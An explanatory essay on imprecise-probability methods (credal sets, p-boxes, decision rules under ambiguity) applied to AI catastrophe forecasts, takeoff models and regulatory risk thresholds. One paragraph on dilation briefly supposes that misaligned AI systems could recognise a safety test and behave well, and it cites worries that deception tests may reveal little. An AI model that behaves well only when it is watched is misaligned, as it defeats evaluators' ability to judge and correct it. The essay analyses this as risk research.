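If four safeguards each fail 30 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all four fail together in 0.8 per cent of cases. If nothing is known about their dependence, the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 30 per cent. It is 30 per cent if the same weakness defeats all four. A developer who reports 0.8 per cent is therefore relying almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

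The bounds also help to compare the effect of dependence between conditions with the effect of a model's structure. Soares's three conditions gave a risk of 5 per cent if disaster requires all three to go badly, and 77.5 per cent if survival requires all three to go well. Without the assumption of independence, those figures become ranges of 0 to 25 per cent and 50 to 100 per cent. The ranges don't overlap, so no assumption about dependence could make the two models agree.

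### Probability boxes and credal networks

A probability box, or p-box, bounds a whole distribution with two cumulative curves. These give the lowest and highest probability that an event happens by each date, or that a quantity stays below each value. The true curve can lie anywhere between them.

In the August 2026 forecasts of when an automated coder would arrive, Kokotajlo gave almost a 90 per cent chance by January 2030, Lifland gave 50 per cent, and Halstead's figure was in between. A p-box around the three forecasts runs from 50 to almost 90 per cent at that date. It also gives ranges of dates, with the median between November 2027 and January 2030 and the date by which arrival is 90 per cent likely between April 2030 and October 2070. Averaging the three curves would merge each forecaster's own uncertainty with the disagreement between them. A p-box keeps them separate, because the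 slope of the curves reflects each forecaster's uncertainty and the gap between the curves reflects the disagreement.

P-boxes can be combined without assuming independence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance that automated coders arrive by January 2030 and a 60 per cent chance that superintelligence follows within three years of their arrival. If the two are independent, the chance of superintelligence by January 2033 is at least 30 per cent. If their dependence is unknown, the Fréchet bound guarantees only that the chance is at least 10 per cent.

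A credal network does something similar for a Bayesian network, the type of diagram SaferAI used to model cyberattacks. As *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) explains, it allows ranges in the tables of conditional probabilities. For instance, an attacker might have a 50 to 70 per cent chance of getting a highly capable AI system, a 30 to 50 per cent chance of success with it, and a 5 to 10 per cent chance without it. The overall chance of success is then between

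0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 17.5 per cent and

0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 38 per cent.

The network also gives a probability range for a cause, given its effect. If an attack succeeds, the probability that the attacker had the better system is between 75 and 96 per cent.

Large networks can be slow to solve exactly, because each extra range doubles the number of combinations of endpoints. SaferAI's experts estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability, and using a range for each of these 50 estimates would give about a million billion combinations. Liell-Cock and Staton describe two shortcuts in their software. One calculates with intervals throughout, which can make the final range too wide. The other searches for the extremes step by step, which can miss the true extreme and make the range too narrow.

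### Learning from evidence

To update a credal set, a modeller applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in it. This works well for moderate ranges but fails for someone who starts with complete ignorance. If p is the prior probability of a hypothesis, and the evidence has probability a if the hypothesis is true and b if it is false, the new probability is

ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

If p can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the result, for any nonzero a and b. Someone who starts with a range of 0 to 100 per cent for AI catastrophe will therefore still have that range after any number of warning signs. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

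Excluding extreme probabilities from the starting range allows learning, but the result then depends on the endpoints the modeller chooses. Suppose three independent warning signs are observed, each nine times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. A starting range of 1 to 99 per cent becomes 88 to almost 100 per cent, while a starting range of 0.01 to 99.99 per cent becomes 7 to almost 100 per cent.

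Repeated trials offer another way to avoid belief inertia, in which evidence fails to narrow the range. Suppose each prior in the set has the weight of two imaginary coin tosses, and the set includes every possible split of that weight between heads and tails. After k heads in n real tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss ranges from k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2). The range is 0 to 100 per cent before any tosses, 50 to 67 per cent after 6 heads in 10, and 59 to 61 per cent after 60 heads in 100. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that belief inertia isn't a problem for a large class of credal sets, whereas Vallinder treats it as a more general difficulty in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. Repeated trials could help with inputs such as the success rate of a common cyberattack, but not with the probability of a catastrophe that can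 happen only once.

#### Evidence that widens a range

New evidence can also make a range wider, which philosophers call dilation. Walley describes a fair coin that someone tosses twice, with an unknown connection between the tosses. The second time, the person might toss the coin normally or place it to match or oppose the first result. Heads has a probability of exactly 50 per cent on each toss, but the probability of two heads is anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent.

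If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the second is 100 per cent for a person who always matches the first result and 0 for one who always opposes it, so the exact 50 per cent widens to a range of 0 to 100. The same happens if the first toss lands tails, so the observer knows in advance that seeing the first toss will replace a precise probability with this range.

The philosopher Roger White considers such cases a serious objection to credal sets. He argues that if people know they will have a range of 0 to 100 per cent tomorrow whatever they see, they should already have it today. Defenders reply that the range is the same after heads as after tails, but the set of distributions behind it is different. A distribution that gives heads on the second toss a 90 per cent chance after heads on the first gives it a 10 per cent chance after tails. A group of people who each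 held one of these distributions would also agree at first and then disagree widely after the first toss, without anyone reasoning badly.

The result of a safety test on an AI system could turn a single probability into a range. Suppose a system has a 40 per cent chance of being misaligned, and aligned systems pass a test 90 per cent of the time. Misaligned systems might pass anywhere from 20 to 99 per cent of the time, because some have obvious faults and others might recognise the test and behave well. If the system passes, the probability that it is misaligned is between 13 and 42 per cent. If it fails, the probability is between 6 and 84 per cent. Carlsmith similarly worries that good results even on tests for deception may reveal much less about a system's objectives than developers would like. In this example, the developer would benefit most from finding out how often misaligned systems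 pass.

For someone who maximises expected value using a single probability, free evidence never makes the expected outcome worse. Dilation also means that this isn't always true with a credal set, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Bradley and Steele with partly rescuing the result. Their earlier paper, *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, explores whether a different updating rule, or limits on which credal sets count as reasonable, could avoid dilation.

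### The case for ranges

Defenders of ranges argue that giving an exact probability implies knowledge nobody has. Someone who has to choose a number might say 80 per cent without having a reason to prefer it to 78. The philosopher Adam Elga, though a critic of ranges, gives an example in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. This evidence doesn't seem to justify any exact probability that the next object is toothpaste.

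A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A coin that landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and a coin that nobody has tossed may both be given a 50 per cent chance of heads. Supporters of precise probabilities reply that the difference appears when new evidence arrives. If every bias was equally likely at the start, one more head raises the probability to 67 per cent for the untested coin, but only to 50.5 per cent for the tested one. This is a good answer where learning is concerned, but it doesn't justify preferring to bet on the tested coin. Supporters of precise probabilities can deny that this preference needs justifying.

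The width of a range isn't a reliable measure of how much evidence someone has. A person who hears two equally good witnesses contradict each other can have plenty of evidence and still give a wide range.

A stronger argument for ranges is that having no opinion does not determine a single probability. Suppose a modeller knows only that AI capability doubles every 4 to 12 months. If all doubling times in that range are equally likely, the chance of a doubling time of six months or less is 25 per cent. The same range can be described as one to three doublings a year, and if all those rates are equally likely, the chance is 50 per cent. To give a single probability, the modeller has to favour one description, although both express the same ignorance. A credal set can include both. This argument applies to any takeoff model with a growth rate among its inputs, and the philosopher Jake Chandler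 has made a general version of it. Supporters of precise probabilities can answer that modellers choose a description based on evidence, but for AI growth rates that evidence is often weak.

### The case against ranges

Critics say that if a single probability of 5.1 per cent is too precise, so are the endpoints of a range from 1.6 to 12.7 per cent. A modeller could put ranges around those endpoints, and then around the endpoints of the new ranges, with no natural place to stop. The philosopher Jon Williamson thinks the best place to stop is a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the practical reply that a model should be only as complicated as its purpose requires, and that ranges can represent some things that single probabilities can't.

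That reply is reasonable but doesn't make the endpoints less arbitrary. How much this matters depends on the conclusion. Someone who claims that the risk is above 1 per cent has to defend only the lower endpoint, and if that endpoint is 1.6 per cent, a small error in it doesn't affect the claim. If the claim is that the risk is above 1.5 per cent, a small error could overturn it as easily as it could with a point estimate.

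Critics also complain that honest ranges are too wide to use. The earlier example of an optimist and a pessimist would give a range from one in a million to 94 per cent, which would barely help a government decide how much to spend on safety. Defenders can reply that the width accurately reflects the disagreement, and that comparisons may still hold across the whole range. *Should you go with your best guess?* accepts that if estimates of our effects on long-term welfare ought to be severely indeterminate, we might be clueless about how our decisions affect the distant future. Critics may see that as a reason to reject ranges, though using a best guess instead wouldn't tell us any more about those effects.

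The third complaint is that ranges can lead to inconsistent choices. In another example, adapted from Elga, someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias is offered two bets in a row. Bet A loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, while bet B wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. The expected value of each ranges from minus $10 to plus $15, so refusing either one seems permissible. But anyone who refuses both gives up a guaranteed $5. A funder could similarly reject one safety project that helps only if alignment is easy and another that helps only if it is hard, even though funding both would be worthwhile in either case.

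Elga originally concluded that no rule for choosing with a credal set could forbid refusing both bets. Other philosophers found rules that do, and he acknowledged this in a correction. But Bradley and Steele argue that one proposed rule gives strange advice in other cases, and that a rule can legitimately permit refusing both. The funder in the example could avoid the problem by considering both projects together, but that is harder if it doesn't know about the second project when it decides on the first.

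### Little use so far in AI risk models

Hardly anyone seems to have applied these methods to AI catastrophe or takeoff. Most research from 2025 and 2026 that combines credal sets with AI has other aims. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) measures how uncertain a classifier is about the label for an input such as an image. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) separates caution about which model is right from caution about bad outcomes under a given model.

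Two other papers are closer to AI safety, but neither estimates the risk of a catastrophe. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a simple AI agent that keeps a set of hypotheses and chooses the action with the best worst-case expected value. In an environment with unknown probabilities, its worst-case results were better than those of standard agents.

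Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, consider a regulator who can judge AI providers only by their systems' test results. They prove that the regulator can design incentives that deter every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one only if the non-compliant distributions of test results form a credal set. Otherwise, a provider might switch at random between two non-compliant models and appear compliant. A checklist that treats failing any one item as non-compliance often violates this condition.

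Carlsmith's low-end and high-end estimates are probably the closest thing to a credal set in the catastrophe models. They involve only the simplest part of the method, multiplying endpoints. A modeller could go further with SaferAI's cyberattack model, which is already a Bayesian network. For the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the modeller could use ranges wide enough to cover both groups' estimates and check whether AI still raises the expected damage across those ranges.

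## Choosing a policy when the probabilities are imprecise

If the probability of catastrophe lies between 1.6 and 12.7 per cent (the result of varying each of Carlsmith's six probabilities by 10 percentage points either way), a safeguard can be worth its price at the top of the range but not at the bottom, so the range alone doesn't settle whether to buy it. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and they sometimes lead to different choices.

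### A safeguard that breaks even at 5 per cent

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss of 100 units, and a government can halve that probability with a safeguard that costs 2.5 units. The expected loss is 100p without the safeguard and 2.5 + 50p with it, so the safeguard breaks even when p is 5 per cent.

| | Expected loss at 1.6% | Expected loss at 12.7% | Largest regret |
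|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1.6 | 12.7 | 3.85 |
| Safeguard | 3.3 | 8.85 | 1.7 |

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed comparing options by their worst expected value across the credal set. Under this rule, the government should buy the safeguard, because doing so reduces the worst expected loss from 12.7 to 8.85. The rule also explains the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn, because each preferred bet has a known chance of winning, while the alternative's chance could be lower.

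Under minimax regret, the government chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret at a given probability is how much its expected loss exceeds that of the best option. Buying the safeguard has its largest regret at a probability of 1.6 per cent, where the expected loss is 3.3 with the safeguard and 1.6 without it, a difference of 1.7. Not buying it has a maximum regret of 3.85, at 12.7 per cent, so the government again buys the safeguard.

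Maximality rules out an option only if some single alternative has a better expected value under every distribution in the set. E-admissibility, which Levi proposed, keeps every option that is best under at least one distribution. Both rules permit the government to buy or not to buy, because buying is better when the probability is above 5 per cent and not buying is better when it is below. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes 2018) notes that the two rules always agree when there are only two options.

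If the safeguard cost 0.5 instead, it would break even at 1 per cent. Buying it would then be better at every probability in the range, and the government would buy it under all four rules. The choice of rule matters only when the break-even probability falls inside the range, so an analyst can avoid some arguments about which rule to use by calculating that probability first.

### Where each rule goes wrong

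The worst-case rule uses only the worst distribution. A government that thought the probability of catastrophe could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent would pay up to 50 for the safeguard, half of everything at stake, without any evidence of danger. In an example from Troffaes, a coin lands heads with a probability between 28 and 70 per cent. One bet pays 2.35 whatever happens, and another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, so its expected value is between 2.28 and 2.70. The worst-case rule favours the sure 2.35, giving up a possible gain of 0.35 in expected value to avoid a possible loss of 0.07. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), on climate-economy models, also finds that the worst-case decision is often too conservative.

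The rule can also lead to a guaranteed loss when decisions are made in sequence. In Walley's coin example, seeing the first toss widens the probability of heads on the second from exactly 50 per cent to a range of 0 to 100. Before the first toss, a person following the rule would pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the second lands heads. Afterwards, the ticket's worst-case value is zero, so they would sell it for a cent and lose 39 cents however the coin lands. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld has argued against the rule in sequential problems and in favour of E-admissibility, according to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018).

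The weakness of minimax regret is that people who use it because they can't justify a single probability still end up acting on one. In the safeguard example, buying has the smaller maximum regret exactly when the midpoint of the range is above the break-even probability. The midpoint of 1.6 and 12.7 per cent is 7.15 per cent, so the government buys. If the upper end were 8 per cent, the midpoint would be 4.8 per cent and the government wouldn't buy. The decision therefore depends heavily on the upper end of the range, which may itself be a guess.

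An option that nobody takes can also reverse the choice. Suppose the government could instead let companies rush, which would bring a benefit of 6 but double the risk.

| | Expected loss at 1.6% | Expected loss at 12.7% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1.6 | 12.7 | 4.4 |
| Safeguard | 3.3 | 8.85 | 6.1 |
| Rush | −2.8 (a gain) | 19.4 | 10.55 |

Minimax regret now favours having no safeguard, although the costs and benefits of the two original options haven't changed. Yet having no safeguard isn't the best option at any probability, because rushing is best below about 5.7 per cent and the safeguard is best above that.

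Maximality and E-admissibility also give different results in this example. Maximality keeps the option of no safeguard, because neither alternative beats it across the whole range of probabilities, but E-admissibility removes it. Troffaes counts such removals in favour of E-admissibility, because a random mixture of the other options can be better under every distribution. Here, choosing the safeguard with probability two-thirds and rushing with probability one-third gives an expected loss a third of a unit lower than no safeguard, whatever the risk. That argument is less persuasive for a government, which could hardly choose at random whether to rush. E-admissibility removes the compromise option of no safeguard but still permits rushing, which could have an expected loss of 19.4.

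The main defect of both rules is that they often leave several options open. In the full version of Troffaes's coin example, maximality keeps four of the six bets and E-admissibility keeps three. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) offers a partial remedy, using regret to pick a shortlist of a chosen length. However, the number of options left gives some idea of how much the evidence has settled, because narrowing the range of probabilities can reduce that number under either rule but never increase it. The worst-case rule lacks this advantage because it usually gives one answer even in complete ignorance.

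### Robust decision making

Robust decision making starts from the policy instead of the probabilities. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed it for long-term problems such as climate and water planning, and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). In outline, the analyst:

1. lists candidate policies, uncertain inputs, alternative equations and a measure of success;
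2. runs each policy through a large number of combinations of inputs and equations;
3. looks for the conditions that the failures have in common;
4. revises the policy to do better under those conditions, and runs it again.

The people responsible wait until then to discuss whether the remaining failures are likely enough to matter. They may be able to agree on a policy without agreeing on the probability of those failures.

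As a small example, suppose the safeguard still costs 2.5, but nobody knows whether it removes a tenth, half or nine-tenths of the risk. The table gives its benefit minus its cost.

| Risk without the safeguard | Removes 10% of risk | Removes 50% | Removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −2.3 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| 6% | −1.9 | +0.5 | +2.9 |
| 12% | −1.3 | +3.5 | +8.3 |

The safeguard produces a net loss in five of the nine cases: whenever it removes only a tenth of the risk, and whenever the risk is only 2 per cent. A government could first run a pilot, costing 0.3, to learn how well the safeguard works, and drop it if it removes only a tenth of the risk. The losses in those three cases would then shrink to 0.3, and the other six results would each get worse by 0.3. The largest remaining loss would be 1.8, where the risk is 2 per cent and the safeguard removes half of it. The government could also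 delay the full purchase until an agreed warning sign appears, if a reliable one exists.

The analyst chose which cases to include, so five failures in nine doesn't mean a 56 per cent chance of failure. The method also can't find a failure that none of the scenarios contains, so it protects much better against wrong numbers than against omitted causes of disaster.

No one seems to have published a full robust decision analysis of AI takeoff or catastrophe, but some researchers recommend the approach. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests using it to decide which emergency capabilities governments should build, since preparing for a broad set of AI scenarios would require far more capabilities than they can afford. It favours capabilities that are useful in many futures or give cheap protection against the worst ones, and recommends a review whenever conditions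 reach agreed signposts. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise using forecasts to structure scenarios rather than optimising around them as point estimates. Their example triggers for revising plans include AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research.

### Policies drawn from a takeoff model

The closest thing to an application is a pair of 2026 models by the economist Li Gan. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a regulator promises that the hazard of losing control of AI will stay below about 4.9 per cent a month, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than at full speed. The regulator doesn't know how productive safety research is, and both promises must hold for every productivity that the regulator can't rule out. This is worst-case reasoning over a range of productivities,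 with no probabilities assigned within the range.

In Gan's scenario, full-speed development from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months, so the deadline allows 30 months. Without protection, the most capable model would pose about 57 times the permitted hazard, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.84 times. At Gan's central value for productivity, each halving takes 2.94 months even with all computing power devoted to safety, so the full reduction takes 17.2 months. If safety research is less than 57 per cent (17.2/30) as productive as Gan's central value, no policy can meet both the hazard limit and the deadline.

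Gan then finds a policy that works if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the central value. The company spends a year on safety research alone and then starts the full-speed path. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, it needs only an eighth of that power for capability research instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. With productivity at 69 per cent of the central value, the probability of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed scenario, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years. It remains unknown whether any policy works when productivity is between 57 and 69 per cent.

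The sensitivity checks give mixed results:

- Replacing the 75 per cent risk with 25, 10 or 5 per cent leaves both productivity limits unchanged. But this robustness is built in, because the ceiling falls in proportion to the risk. If the law fixed the ceiling at 4.9 per cent, the lower limit would fall from 57 per cent of the central productivity to about 35 for a full-speed risk of 25 per cent, and to about 11 for a risk of 5 per cent.
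- With a takeoff of 36 months instead of 18, all but one of the main comparisons between policies keep their direction.
- Across ten versions of how safety research works, minimum shares of computing power for safety and customers always lower the risk, by 15 to 71 percentage points. The effect of a monthly ceiling ranges from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise.
- If safety research achieves nothing at all, those minimum shares raise the risk by 5.4 points, because development slows and the world spends longer with dangerous systems.

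The best timing for a pause is more robust. Gan tested a 12-month pause in four cases, varying whether safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff and whether half of early safety knowledge becomes obsolete. Pausing immediately was best, or within about three percentage points of best, in all four. Such small regrets make an immediate pause attractive even to someone who can't say which case is true. However, all four cases use the central value for productivity.

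The companion model, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), concerns a pause agreed between two rival countries. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so with each month that passes, a country that cheats could catch up faster and the other would have less time to respond. In the main example, cooperation is sustainable until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Changing how the countries would share control after a contested race puts the limit anywhere from month 2.9 to month 25.7. The response time shrinks in all of these checks, but how long cooperation lasts depends heavily on the assumptions.

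A structural assumption about when the danger ends matters even more when only the leading country pauses. If all danger ends once either country completes its takeoff, a 12-month pause with safety research lowers the global probability of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. If the other country's takeoff stays dangerous until it also finishes, the same pause lowers the probability only from 99 to 94 per cent. The main risk figures in both models also come from the judgements of one group, the AI Futures Project.

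### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would reject such figures as a basis for law. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is past frequency, but human extinction from AI resembles nothing that has happened before. The second is a reliable theory. Astronomers can use physics to estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from small ones, but AI has no equivalent theory. The third is judgement, and in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament a fairly high estimate among the AI experts was at least 100 times a fairly low one among the superforecasters.

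A good record on other questions doesn't help much, in their view, because scoring rules barely penalise people who overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. If the two answer different questions, telling them apart reliably with the logarithmic score would take around a hundred million forecasts. That figure overstates the difficulty, since by a rough calculation about 100,000 would be enough if both answered the same questions, or about 1,000 if every question had a true probability below 1 per cent. Still, even a thousand resolved questions about rare events would be weak evidence of skill at forecasting an AI takeover.

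Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. Besides a selection effect like the one Froolow suggested, they point out that under the logarithmic score, a forecaster risks an unlimited penalty by answering zero but very little by answering 1 per cent. Their main objection is political, however. They don't mind companies using the forecasts, but think that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, particularly when the restriction burdens some people more than others. They give the example of a ban on openly released models.

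The philosopher Huw Price makes the opposing case in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), though he is responding to a dismissive editorial in *Nature* rather than to Narayanan and Kapoor. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Contested and imprecise probabilities are normal in risk management, and when a choice can't be avoided, there is nothing better to work with. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of one in 100,000 per launch, while engineers put it at about one in 100. NASA still had to decide whether to launch or cancel the flight.

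Price acknowledges the objection that this principle could forbid almost anything if someone claims the harm would be large enough. Price replies that claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider those numbers baseless, so the reply won't persuade them. Price also argues, more convincingly, that a government that refuses a safeguard with a break-even probability of 1 per cent is acting as if the risk were below 1 per cent, even if it never states a number.

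Much of the dispute is therefore about who bears the burden of proof. Price thinks it falls on those who would dismiss the risk, because wrongly dismissing a catastrophe would do so much harm. This is close to the worst-case rule. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who would restrict others. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. In terms of credal sets, they extend the range down to almost zero. Maximality then permits forgoing any safeguard that has no other benefits, including the one that costs 0.5. Minimax regret and the worst-case rule still favour buying it if the upper end of the range stays at 12.7 per cent. A commenter on AI as Normal Technology added that anyone who distrusts the forecasts can't be confident that restrictions would increase the risk either.

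Both sides could accept a policy cheap enough to be worthwhile at almost any probability. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* uses "low-regret" in this everyday sense. IFP, a US think tank, recommends measures such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre. That budget would pay for itself if it cut the annual chance of a $1 trillion loss by one in 12,000. The calculation is robust to the size of the risk, but it assumes that the centre reduces that risk.

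### Risk thresholds

Setting a legal threshold requires more from a model than making a spending decision does, because the regulator has to say whether a system is above or below the line. Current laws mostly don't state a probability. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by severity, as a risk that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the EU's AI Act bans some uses outright. Company policies usually set capability thresholds, using phrases such as "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon.

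Touzet and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in which regulators compare a developer's risk estimate with a tolerance threshold set in advance. When the estimate is a range, the system passes if the whole range is below the threshold and fails if the whole range is above it. If the threshold falls inside the range, the law has to specify whether the system passes. With a range of 1.6 to 12.7 per cent and a threshold of 5 per cent, a regulator who requires proof of safety would block the system, and one who requires proof of danger would allow it.

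Missing scenarios make it even harder to show that a system is safe. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report noted that many current models cover only some routes to disaster, so they give something like a lower bound on the total risk. Showing that the risk is below a threshold requires an upper bound. If the limit is 1 per cent and the modelled routes add up to 0.4 per cent, the system hasn't passed, because routes outside the model could add another 0.6 percentage points or more. If the modelled routes add up to 2 per cent and the estimates are sound, the system fails regardless of what the model omits. Partial models can therefore justify restricting a system more easily than clearing it. They can also help to choose between safeguards, for which Jackson and colleagues consider lower-bound or directional estimates adequate.

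The level of the threshold is as contentious as the estimate. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a cap on existential risk of, for example, 1 per cent per company per month. But three companies at that cap for 30 months could together create a 59 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan suggests that a regulator could limit cumulative hazard instead, which would bound the total directly.

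Price proposes commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. It isn't clear whether the AI equivalent of a flight should be a new model, a year or the whole transition to advanced AI. No existing risk model could show that a system meets such a standard. As with the particle accelerators, even a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument could outweigh the calculated risk.

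Other industries don't rely on probabilities alone for their worst hazards. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements that rule out certain events. AI developers can't yet give strong guarantees of that kind because they don't understand the internal workings of AI well enough. Until they can, a regulator could impose obligations when something inspectors can observe crosses a threshold, such as a capability test result or the share of research that AI carries out. Setting these thresholds still requires a judgement about risk, but a company and its regulator can at least agree on whether the company has crossed one.
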